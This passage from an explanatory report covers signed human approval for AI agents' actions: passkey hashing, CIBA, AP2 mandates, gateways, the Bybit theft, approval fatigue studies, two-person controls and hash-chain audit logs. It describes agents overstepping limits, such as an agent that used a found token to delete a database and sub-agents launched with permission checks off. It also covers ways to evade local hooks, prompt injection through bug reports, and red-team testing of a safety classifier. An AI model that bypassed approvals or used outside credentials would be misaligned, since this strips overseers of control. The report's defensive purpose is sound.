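An ordinary passkey signature at that moment proves only that Mara logged in again. Delitz (2026) explains in *Passkey Signing*, written for the passkey software company Corbado, that the signature shows someone used a certain key at a certain site a moment ago. The signed challenge is a random value with no connection to the table. Only the service's own log links the touch to the deletion, and Delitz notes that the other party in a dispute can contest such a log. Malicious code on her laptop could also wait for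 her to approve a harmless deletion, then send a different command.

### Putting the action into the signature

Yubico's *Using WebAuthn for Signing* explains how to sign a document with an existing kind of passkey. The service uses a hash of the document as the challenge, as Ganesan's design does with a mandate. A command also needs a *nonce* (a random value that the service uses only once) and an expiry time, because otherwise someone could reuse an old approval.

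Suppose the database service requires this kind of approval for every deletion in production. Mara's agent asks to delete "orders_old", a table left over from a software change.

1. **Write the action in a fixed format.** The service holds the command and creates this record:

```
service=https://db.example.com
action=delete_table
database=production
table=orders_old
agent=coding-agent-7
approver=mara
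nonce=9f2c61d07be84a35c1d80e46a7f3b25e
expires=1796472300
```

2. **Hash it.** The service computes *h* = SHA-256(record) and sends *h* to Mara's browser as the passkey challenge.
3. **Sign it.** A page shows Mara the details. If she approves, her browser puts *h* into the client data, and her security key signs as it would for a login.
4. **Verify it.** The service rebuilds the record from the command it is about to run, hashes it and compares the result with the challenge in the client data. It also makes the usual passkey checks, and confirms that the user verification flag is 1, that Mara may approve deletions and that the request has not expired.
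5. **Execute it once.** The service marks the nonce as used and runs the command. Checking and marking the nonce must be a single, indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of the approval could arrive together and both pass.

The format has to be fixed because the hash depends on every byte. If two programs put the fields in different orders, they would compute different hashes for the same command, and a genuine approval would fail. The format must also forbid line breaks inside a value. Otherwise, an attacker could choose a table name that contains a second "table=" line, and two programs might read different table names from the command Mara approved.

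The nonce also keeps the challenge unpredictable, as W3C requires. Without it, anyone could work out the hash of a routine command in advance.

Now suppose malicious code changes "orders_old" to "orders" after Mara signs, to delete the live table. The service rebuilds the record with the new name and gets a different hash, *h*′, which does not match the *h* in the client data, so it refuses the command. Replacing *h* with *h*′ in the client data would invalidate the signature, so the attacker would need a new signature from Mara.

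The protection starts only when she signs. If the attacker changes the name before then and she doesn't notice, her signature will be valid for the wrong table. The next section covers this problem.

An approval also covers only the table's name, so it would still apply if a colleague restored important data to "orders_old" while the request was waiting. An Internet-Draft at the IETF identifies a similar problem with financial agents, whose mandate does not show whether the conditions behind it still hold when they act. The database service could reduce the risk by adding the table's version number to the record and checking it again just before the deletion.

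### Sending the request to another device

Mara approves the deletion on the laptop where her agent runs, so malware there could change what she sees. She might also be away from her desk. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), known as CIBA, specifies a way to send the request to a separate device, usually a phone.

1. The software that needs approval contacts the login service directly, proves its own identity and identifies Mara. It can include a short *binding message*, which appears on both devices so that she can tell that they concern the same request.
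2. The login service returns a request identifier with an expiry time, and contacts Mara's phone.
3. Mara authenticates on her phone, then approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the software receives an access token. It may have to ask the login service every few seconds whether she has decided. The request identifier works for only one successful token request.

Someone who knows Mara's username might send her unwanted requests, hoping she approves one. CIBA therefore has an optional *user code*, a secret other than her password that the software must supply to start a request. Fernandez and colleagues forbid the software to store this code, so Mara would have to enter it for every request, which would be inconvenient when an agent is working while she is away.

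In March 2026, IBM, the identity company Auth0 and Yubico presented a design that uses CIBA for AI agents. In a post written with Yubico, IBM's Kaul explains that IBM's agents propose actions and a policy engine decides which ones need a person's approval. Auth0 sends the approver a request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For high-risk actions, the approver must also tap a YubiKey.

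How much the approver sees depends on the configuration. According to Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization*, a request can optionally include structured details of the transaction. The binding message is a poor substitute because Auth0 limits it to 64 characters and does not permit a dollar sign, so even Kaul's short example would have to go in the structured details. Auth0 sends requests to its phone app by default. Customers can also turn on email, which Auth0 considers less secure because of phishing.

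Kaul says that the tap proves the approver is physically present, prevents replay and ties the approval to a verified identity, and that the design provides non-repudiation. These are the vendors' claims, and the last goes too far, because a tap alone does not show who tapped. Kaul does not specify whether the YubiKey signs the amount and the vendor's name. If it signs only a random challenge, the link between the tap and the $500,000 still depends on the login service's records.

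CIBA does not require the approver to sign the action. The login service issues a token, so the database service has to trust the login service's account of what Mara approved. A company could combine the two methods by sending the deletion record to Mara's phone and having a passkey there sign its hash. The database service could then check her approval directly.

### A separate key for signing

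A passkey signature on an action's hash is awkward to use outside WebAuthn, because the hash is only one part of what the key signs. Software that checks signed PDFs, for example, would not recognize the signature. *Add "sign" extension* (Lundberg, 2024) proposes letting authenticators also sign arbitrary data with a separate key associated with the passkey.

Yubico included a preview of this extension, now called previewSign, in firmware 5.8 for its YubiKeys in July 2026. Biometric Update's *YubiKey 5.8 brings hardware-backed authorization to passkeys* reports that Yubico is promoting it partly for approving the actions of AI agents. In Yubico's example, someone must touch the key before an automated workflow can change a production database.

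| | Ordinary passkey with an action hash | previewSign |
|---|---|---|
| Key | The login key | A separate signing key |
| What the key signs | Authenticator data and a hash of the client data, which contains the action's hash | Exactly the bytes it receives, typically the action's hash |
| Who can check the signature | Software that understands WebAuthn | Any software that supports the same standard signature algorithm |
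| Evidence of a touch or PIN | Flags in each signed message | A policy set when the device creates the key, which attestation can confirm |
| Evidence of the site | In each signed message | Only if the signed data include it |

The simpler signature would help an auditor without WebAuthn software, but it contains less evidence about how Mara approved the action. To show that the key required a touch, the company would have to produce the attestation made when the key was created. The action record would also have to include the service name, nonce and expiry time, because the extension does not add them.

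Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* describes how a service can derive many public keys from one YubiKey without anyone touching it again, though each signature still needs a touch. Outsiders cannot tell that two of these keys came from the same device, which protects Mara's privacy when she deals with several organizations. Her employer would need its own record of which keys are hers to identify her from her signatures.

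The extension is a developer preview, and Yubico warns that its algorithm will change and advises against using the extension in production. Developers can use it through Yubico's software, but Delitz reports that no stable browser supported it as of September 2026. Companies that want signed approvals today can use ordinary passkeys with a hash of the action.

### Payments

Payments are the most developed use of action-specific approval. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires *dynamic linking* for many electronic payments. The bank or other payment provider must show the payer the amount and the recipient, and create an authentication code specific to both. The code becomes invalid if either changes, and the provider may accept it only once.

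This resembles the deletion protocol, but covers only the details the law specifies. For a batch of payments, for example, the code must be specific to the total and the recipients. Suppose Mara approves €1,000 for one supplier and €9,000 for another. If an attacker swapped the amounts, the total and the recipients would stay the same, so a code that met only this minimum would still be valid. A hash of the complete payment list would detect the swap.

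Secure Payment Confirmation, a W3C specification based on WebAuthn, applies dynamic linking to passkeys. The browser shows the payer the amount and the recipient in its own window, and adds them to the client data that the authenticator signs. A shop's page therefore cannot show one amount in that window and get a signature on another. The bank can check the signed details against the payment it receives.

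The EU is revising its payment rules. Member states' ambassadors approved the agreed texts on 22 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the texts clarify when strong authentication applies, including for payments that merchants initiate.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adapts signed approval to AI agents that shop. On 28 April 2026, Google released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, and Mastercard contributed a compatible framework, Verifiable Intent. The Alliance gave no timeline for draft specifications, according to PPC Land (2026).

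AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides an approval into a *Checkout Mandate* and a *Payment Mandate*. The merchant uses the Checkout Mandate to check that the agent may buy certain goods, and the companies that handle the money use the Payment Mandate to check that the agent may pay for them. Each mandate contains a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, which lists the final goods and prices, so an agent cannot use either mandate for a different purchase.

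If the buyer is present, they see the final checkout and approve it on a *trusted surface*, a screen controlled by ordinary software with no language model involved. AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires conventional, predictable code to check the mandates.

### Buying while the person is absent

A person may not be available when a purchase becomes possible. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants an agent to buy shoes when the price falls below $100. The buyer has to approve the conditions before anyone knows the final price or date.

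1. The agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy. The buyer confirms this on a trusted surface, for example with a fingerprint.
2. This produces signed *open mandates*, which contain the buyer's conditions, the agent's public key and normally an expiry time. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the task.
3. When the agent finds a suitable offer, the merchant signs the checkout. The agent then signs *closed mandates* for that exact purchase with its own private key.
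4. The merchant checks that the agent's key matches the one in the open Checkout Mandate and that the purchase meets every condition. The payment companies make similar checks on the Payment Mandate.

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* illustrates this with the purchase of a specific pair of sneakers. The open mandate names the product and one permitted merchant, and lasts an hour. Nineteen seconds later, the agent signs the closed mandate for a $199 pair. In another example, the buyer wants one pair of socks and one pair of shoes, either red or blue. A checkout fails if it includes both colors of shoe or leaves out the socks.

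A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet a request can require the buyer to return and confirm it. This is useful because some wishes are hard to turn into exact conditions. AP2's documentation gives the example of a buyer who wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000, close to the main stage. Software can easily check the price and quantity, but it can check the location only if someone has listed the acceptable seats. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) likewise treats the amount and merchant as enforceable limits, but treats a product's color or size only as descriptive information.

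AP2 also has to prevent an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases. It forbids the agent to present another open mandate before receiving a rejection for the previous one. But this rule works only if the agent follows it, and AP2 otherwise treats the agent as a potential attacker. A careful payment company would also keep its own list of the open mandates it has already accepted.

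AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign the open mandate in place of the buyer, if the merchant and payment companies trust that company. The sneaker example uses a key labeled as the agent provider's. A mandate signed this way proves that the provider vouched for the buyer's approval. If the buyer later denies having approved, investigators will also need the provider's evidence of what happened on the trusted surface.

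In Verifiable Intent, a key on the user's device signs the user's instructions. A payment-credential provider first issues a credential, valid for about a year, that links this key to the user. The user can then sign an approval for a final purchase, valid for about 15 minutes, or set limits for an agent, valid for 24 hours to 30 days. The agent signs each final purchase within those limits with its own key, and each signature is valid for about five minutes. Long-lasting limits are convenient for monitoring prices, but someone who stole the agent's key could keep making purchases within them until the limits expired or were revoked.

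### Choosing which actions need approval

If Mara had to approve every command, she would gain little from using an agent. Kaul suggests requiring approval for transfers above a set amount, payments to new recipients, access to highly sensitive documents, code releases to critical systems and security actions that could take a system offline. These categories are a reasonable start, but each needs a precise definition. For example, a rule to protect production data should cover any command that destroys it, because a rule that covers only "delete table" would let an agent delete every row or overwrite the data without approval.

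European payment law is a useful model because it includes detailed exemptions. A provider may skip strong authentication for a remote payment of up to €30 if earlier payments since the last strong authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Without the limits on earlier payments, a thief could split a large payment into many small ones. An agent could likewise destroy a table a few rows at a time, so a database service should count deletions over a period as well as check each one.

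A provider may also exempt payments to recipients on the payer's trusted list from strong authentication, but must require it for changes to the list. Similarly, a database service could exempt temporary tables that the agent created, and require a signature to expand that exemption.

Whether an action needs a signature also depends on how easily it can be undone. If a service keeps deleted data for 48 hours, as Railway now does, Mara can reverse a mistaken deletion in that time even if she didn't approve it beforehand. Permanently erasing the saved copy should require a signature. So should sending customer records to an outsider, because nobody can reliably retrieve them.

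Neither the agent nor the person who wants its task finished quickly should control the list of actions that need sign-off. The service provider knows which commands can cause permanent damage, so it can set a minimum list. The company that owns the data can add to that list, and Mara can add more in her agent's mandate. None of them should be able to remove a requirement that someone with more authority has set. In payments, the law sets the requirements, and providers that use its exemption for low-risk transactions must have their methods and fraud rates audited at least once a year.

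Auth0's approval requests expire after at most five minutes, so an agent that runs overnight would often receive no answer. The company could have someone on call to approve urgent actions, or let Mara sign narrow limits in advance, as AP2 allows. If neither is safe enough, the agent should stop and leave the action until morning.

### Where to enforce the requirement

A signed approval gives no protection if the agent can act without one. The blogger embesozzi describes a framework, built at the identity company TwoGenIdentity, that can use *hooks*, small programs that a coding agent runs before it uses a tool. A hook can pause Claude Code before a sensitive command and request a passkey approval. This is easy to add and catches many honest mistakes. But the hook runs on the user's computer, where an agent with enough access might change the settings or run a script that reaches a database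 by another route.

The database service is the safest place to enforce the requirement, because every deletion has to pass through it. It can refuse any deletion that lacks a valid approval, no matter which program sends the command or which token it uses. In the PocketOS case, such a check at Railway would have stopped the deletion even though the agent had found a working token.

Many older services cannot check signed approvals, so a company can put a separate server, called a *gateway*, in front of them to inspect each request before passing it on. The framework that embesozzi describes also enforces rules at gateways, and the software company MuleSoft has added CIBA approval to its own gateway for agents' high-risk operations. The agent must not be able to change the gateway's rules, and the database must reject connections that bypass the gateway.

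Yubico and Delinea, a company that manages privileged access, have announced an integration in which Delinea's platform holds a sensitive action, such as a production release, until a human sponsor signs a token with a YubiKey. Yubico's Albert Biketi said that hardware attestation or runtime enforcement alone leaves organizations exposed, according to Biometric Update's *AI agent identity and next‑gen enterprise authentication prominent at RSAC 2026* (2026). Biketi was promoting a product that provides both, but his argument is sound, because requiring a signature cannot stop a deletion if the database never checks for one.

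## Whether the approver understood, and when two people must approve

A signature over an action's details shows which command Mara's key approved, but not whether she read it. W3C's WebAuthn standard defines consent as agreeing with what one is being asked, which includes "reading and understanding prompts". Authenticators can report a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint, but they cannot measure whether the person read and understood the prompt.

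Suppose Mara approves a deletion she would have refused if she had understood it. The page may have shown "orders_old" while her key signed a command to delete "orders".

Or the summary may have been accurate but left out something important. She can't tell from "Delete orders_old" that the finance team's monthly report still uses that table. Coding agents often cause this problem when they ask to run a script by name, because any harmful command is inside the script and doesn't appear in the request.

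Alternatively, the display may have been correct and complete, but Mara approved out of habit because the last fifty requests had been harmless. These failures need different remedies, since a better display won't help an approver who doesn't look at it, and a false one can fool even an approver who reads carefully.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, using genuine signatures from its authorized staff. Bybit managed the funds through Safe{Wallet}, a *multi-signature wallet*, which moves money only after several people sign the same transaction. NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* explains that Bybit required at least three signers. They reviewed what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

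The security company Sygnia investigated and found altered code in the cloud storage that supplied Safe's web interface, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. The signers' browsers loaded this code, which changed the transaction when Bybit tried to move its funds. Finance Magnates reported that someone removed the code from Safe's storage two minutes after the theft, but that copies remained in the browsers' saved files.

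Sygnia and the security firm Verichains, in separate investigations, found no sign that the attackers had broken into Bybit's own systems. Safe said Sygnia had also found no flaw in the blockchain program that controls the wallet. DL News reported that Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced all its credentials. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean government.

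The signing protocol in the previous section would not have stopped this attack. It compares the command with what the approver signed, and here the two matched. Requiring three signers did not help much either, because they all relied on the same altered interface.

The signers could also have checked the transaction on the hardware device that held their keys, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved it without verifying its full details there. The theft therefore involved a skipped check as well as a false display.

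### Trusted displays

A *trusted display* is a screen whose contents the likely attacker cannot change. A window that the browser itself draws is enough against a dishonest shop's web page, but not against malware that controls the whole laptop. Safe's website might have been a reliable place to check a transaction if the only threat had been a thief inside Bybit, but it was useless against someone who had altered the website.

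When a security key has no screen, W3C expects the computer to show the key's prompts, so Mara has to trust the computer to display correctly what she is signing. A phone used as the authenticator can show the request on its own screen.

The details must also be readable. A small device may show only a hash or a long string of program data. Mara could check a hash by recalculating it on another computer, but she is unlikely to do this several times a day. A sentence such as "Give control of this wallet to a new owner" is much more useful, provided the device generates it from the transaction itself.

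An agent that operates Mara's computer may be able to click the approval prompt itself if the prompt is an ordinary button on her screen. Requiring a touch on a security key prevents this, but an agent that controls the browser could still change the text around the request and wait for her to touch the key.

Sending the request to her phone is safer, because an attacker who controlled the agent would have to compromise the phone too. This works only if the agent cannot operate the phone, for example through software that mirrors the phone's screen on the laptop. The description on the phone should also come from the database service, which has the actual command it will run. If the agent writes the description, the phone could show her a false one.

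### Evidence of approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* cites an early Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

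A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, because if 97% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. But people also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, so the two rates do not measure the same thing.

A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding exercise. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

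Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic's *classifier*, an AI model that automatically checks an agent's actions, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. That decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue during the session cannot explain why about 83% of testers approved the command near the start. They may have brought a habit of approving from their everyday work, failed to recognize the danger, or taken less care because the code and data were not theirs.

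Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic checks the default in a product it sells. Its article does not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the study, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous one. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, and the testers performed poorly regardless of how good the classifier was.

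Anthropic had already reached a similar view of its own staff in its February 2026 risk report. It judged that employees' review of Claude Code's commands was weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because reviewers almost never found anything malicious. Most users also approved code changes and simple commands automatically.

### Ways to improve approvals

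The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. Many users already reduce the prompts themselves, sometimes dangerously. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

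*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) recounts an accident of this kind at Anthropic. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions caused the agent to launch other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

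A *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, is a safer way to reduce prompts. If Mara's agent can only access a disposable copy of the database, she does not need to approve each command. But someone has to reconfigure the sandbox whenever the agent needs a new tool or connection.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier screens actions in place of most approval prompts. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval.

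Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used the findings to improve the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use may differ.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the controlled study because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In addition, an AI model graded the harm.

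Automated screening weakens accountability. If the classifier allows a deletion, there is evidence only that Mara chose to work in a mode that permitted it, not that she approved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual review for work that affects other teams.

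People can also undo the benefit of screening by ignoring its warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged faulty training environments for the company's models, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so some of the faulty environments stayed in use longer.

**Clearer summaries.** A human approver needs the same kind of information that Claude Code's classifier uses. The classifier receives the current state of the repository before it judges a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether a destination is public or private before it judges an upload. For Mara's deletion, the prompt could show how many rows the table holds, when a program last read it and whether a backup exists. Ordinary software can get these facts from the database. The prompt should show only a few facts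 and make them prominent, because a page of technical detail would encourage her to click the button without reading.

**Delays.** A ten-second countdown doesn't ensure that Mara reads the request. A longer delay is more useful if someone can use it to check the request by another route. For example, if Bybit's wallet had held any change of control for a day, staff could have inspected the pending transaction with software that did not come from Safe. Delays are inconvenient for urgent work, so they suit rare actions such as transferring ownership or erasing the last backup.

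### Two-person approval

For the most dangerous actions, a service can require approval from two people. Suppose Mara's agent asks to delete a production table, and both Mara and her colleague Omar must approve. Each signs the hash of the same action record. The service checks both signatures and confirms that they belong to different people, so two passkeys registered to Mara would not be enough, nor would one from Mara and one from her agent.

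Requiring two people to approve an action makes a stolen key less useful, because the thief also needs another person's approval. It can also catch mistakes, but it catches fewer when both reviewers tend to make the same ones.

Suppose Mara and Omar each miss 30% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of bad requests (0.3 × 0.3) get past both of them. The table shows this rate for other invented cases.

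| Situation | Calculation | Bad requests that both approve |
|---|---|---|
| Mara and Omar judge independently | 30% × 30% | 9% |
| A false display fools both of them on one bad request in ten; they judge the rest independently | 10% + (90% × 9%) | 18.1% |
| Omar copies Mara's approval half the time and otherwise judges independently | 30% × (50% + 50% × 30%) | 19.5% |
| Omar always copies Mara | 30% × 100% | 30% |

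Adding reviewers cannot solve the problem when they all see the same false display, as Bybit's three signers did. With three independent reviewers in the second case, the result falls only to about 12.4%, and adding more can never bring it below 10%.

Reviewers may also take less care when they know someone else will check. If this raised Mara's and Omar's individual miss rates from 30% to 55%, together they would miss just over 30%, slightly more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

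Anthropic's study of testers shows two reviewers making overlapping mistakes, although one of them was the classifier rather than a person. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they should have caught 13.6% of those, or about 16, but they caught 6. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognize too. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

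A company can make its reviewers more independent. Omar should open the request on his own device, preferably through different software, and decide before he sees Mara's answer. He should know enough about the database to judge the request, and he should be free to refuse it. Refusing is harder if Mara is his manager.

A second approval also takes time and causes more good requests to be refused. If Mara and Omar each wrongly refuse 3% of good requests, together they will block almost 6%. If they had to review every command, Omar would soon develop the same habits as Mara. Two-person approval therefore works best for a short list of rare and serious actions. It also assumes that the two people are not colluding, a problem that a later section covers.

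### Protecting model weights from a company's own staff

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are among the most sensitive files an AI company has. Someone who copied them could run the model without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. RAND, a US research organization, warned in a 2024 report that protecting weights adequately might soon require far more investment than companies were on course to make.

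Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, from July 2023, proposed two-person approval for access to critical production systems. Nobody has permanent access under this system. An employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and receives it for a limited time. Large technology companies already used this method to protect against advanced attackers and dishonest employees.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company put the idea into practice when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stronger set of protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). To reach model weights, an employee must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get authorization from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic says these controls are meant to make a takeover of any one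 account less likely to expose the weights.

By February 2026, Anthropic's risk report applied the two-party requirement to weights and "other sensitive resources". The August report still lists two-party approval for weights among ten notable controls, according to rud.is, but it withholds caveats about six of them without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether two-party approval has important exceptions. In the 2025 report, Anthropic acknowledged that it was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

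#### Employees outside the scope

Anthropic does not claim that its ASL-3 protections stop "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as anyone, whatever their skill, who has permanent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. This definition includes the people who use the two-person approval system. Needing a second person's approval still makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic does not claim that its defenses as a whole would stop them.

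Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, shortly before relying on it when it activated ASL-3 that month. According to Anthropic's published policy history (2026), the company had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI systems could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of researchers, it recommends that even insiders with the highest level of access not gain much ability to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls or monitoring that restrict everyone, including the chief executive. It would also require security roughly equal to SL4, the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations alone. For current models, it commits to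 maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections.

A chief executive could put pressure on an approver, and an administrator could change the approval software. Changes to that software also need independent review, to limit the administrator's power. In 2025, Anthropic introduced extra reviews for some changes to code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. It also required cryptographic signatures on changes and made particular teams responsible for critical files.

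Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but if Claude also wrote the change, the writer and the reviewer may have the same blind spots. For sensitive files, a human reviewer from another team would be more independent.

#### Access that nobody has to approve

Two-person approval only protects access that someone has to request. An attacker who takes over a program with standing access to the weights doesn't need approval. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data.

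Cloud companies present a similar difficulty. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage covered any espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all offer Claude models through their cloud services. Anthropic's internal approval system cannot control these companies' employees, so Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent protections, including approval controls for access to deployed models.

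Anthropic also plans to monitor what insiders do after they gain access. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027, and to have AI search them for worrying behavior by employees and AI systems. This could expose an employee who obtained approval honestly and then misused it, but perhaps only after the harm was done.

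Controls on weights also do not govern who uses the model. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took the weights, and the contractors did not need them because the key let them use the model without anyone's approval.

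## Records that show who authorized what

A signed approval is useful in a later dispute only if someone has kept it and everything needed to check it. Suppose the database service deletes the "orders_old" table after Mara approves. Three months later, the finance team discovers that it needed the table, and Mara does not remember the request. What the company can establish depends on the records that it and the service kept that day.

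### What a record should contain

| Field | Entry for Mara's deletion | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Account "mara", linked to an employee file | The company, which checked her identity |
| Credential | ID of her security key's passkey, with its registration date and attestation | The database service |
| Agent and version | coding-agent-7, its model version, and a hash of its instructions and tool list | The software that launched the agent |
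| Mandate | Hash of a mandate that allows production deletions with fresh approval | Mara's signature on the mandate |
| Exact action | Delete table "orders_old" in production at db.example.com | The database service |
| Approval | Mara's signature, the data it covers and its meaning ("approved") | Mara's security key |
| Time | 5 December 2026; approved 12:02:10 UTC, executed 12:02:14 UTC | The database service's clock |
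| Outcome | Table deleted; recoverable copy kept for 48 hours | The database service |

The service should keep Mara's public key and its registration details even after she replaces the passkey, so an investigator can still check the signature.

The agent's version is harder to establish. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card, a developer's description of a model, does not prove cryptographically that the deployed model matches the description. An agent's instructions and tools can also change while its name stays the same. A hash of the instructions would reveal such a change, but the database service must rely on the software that launches the agent to report the hash correctly.

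In Ganesan's Agent Authenticator design, the authenticator records whether it allowed an action, obtained a person's approval or refused. It has no information about whether the table was deleted, so the database service has to record that. Refusals are worth keeping too, because they distinguish an agent that tried to delete the table six times before asking Mara from one that asked first.

US rules on electronic records (govinfo, 2020) require a signed record to show what the signature means, such as approval, responsibility or authorship. If Omar signs only to confirm that a backup exists, nobody should later read his signature as approval of the deletion.

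Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log their intent as well as their actions. An agent's explanation of its reasons is only a claim, so the prompts and data it received, which the same draft proposes tracking, are better evidence. If a malicious bug report tricked an agent into publishing customer records, a saved copy of the report would show where the instruction came from.

### Hash chains and outside witnesses

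Someone with enough access to an ordinary log file can rewrite the entry about Mara's deletion without leaving a trace. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable by including each record's hash in the calculation for the next. Ganesan's authenticator uses a hash chain but the design gives no formula. A common version works like this, with the deletion as record 412:

1. **Hash the record.** The authenticator computes *d*₄₁₂ = SHA-256(record 412).
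2. **Extend the chain.** It joins this hash to the previous chain value and hashes the result, so *c*₄₁₂ = SHA-256(*c*₄₁₁ ‖ *d*₄₁₂). The newest value, the *chain head*, depends on every record so far.
3. **Sign the record.** The authenticator uses its evidence key, which the agent cannot reach.
4. **Give the head to other services.** Whenever the authenticator signs a request to a service, it includes the current head. The database service and the code repository therefore each hold copies that Mara's company does not control.
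5. **Register the head.** At intervals, the authenticator sends the head to a *transparency service*, an outside log that accepts signed statements and returns a receipt for each.

If an administrator changes record 412 to name Omar instead of Mara, *d*₄₁₂, *c*₄₁₂ and every later chain value change too. The administrator could recalculate them all within seconds, so a chain that stays inside the company detects only careless tampering. But the database service still has a head from the original chain, and recalculating the chain from the altered records does not produce that head.

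The administrator would also need new signatures. Ganesan's evidence key is *forward-secure*, which means someone who steals the current key cannot forge signatures from earlier periods.

For the receipts, Ganesan proposes SCITT, an architecture for transparency services. Such services commonly arrange their statements in a tree of hashes, hashing the statements in pairs, then the results in pairs, until a single value, the root, remains. A receipt contains the service's signature on the root and the hashes needed to connect one statement to it, about 20 for a tree of a million statements. If the service later drops the statement or shows different logs to different people, the receipt is evidence against it.

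| Event | What an investigator could see |
|---|---|
| Someone edits a record after an outside service received a later head | The records no longer match that head |
| Someone removes the newest records before any head covering them leaves the machine | Nothing from the chain alone, though a service's own log may show the missing actions |
| Someone stops the authenticator | A gap in its regular signed "heartbeat", but not what happened during the gap |
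| Someone gets a false record into the log at the start | Nothing, because the chain protects false records as well as true ones |
| The agent edits a local file | Only a report from the agent's own software, labeled as such |
| The agent uses a credential from outside the authenticator | No record in the chain |

Ganesan calls the design "tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof". If tampering breaks the chain, the agent immediately loses its credential.

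The last row of the table describes the most serious gap. Ganesan argues that every action that touches a service passes through the authenticator, because each one needs its signature. This fails if the agent uses another credential, as in the PocketOS case, where even a perfect hash chain would have had no record of the deletion. A company can look for such cases by comparing the authenticator's records with each service's log. If the database service's log lists a deletion that the authenticator's records do not, someone or something used another route.

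### What a valid signature leaves open

Even if the record is intact and the signature is valid, Mara might say that a thief used her key, that her screen showed a different table, or that someone threatened her.

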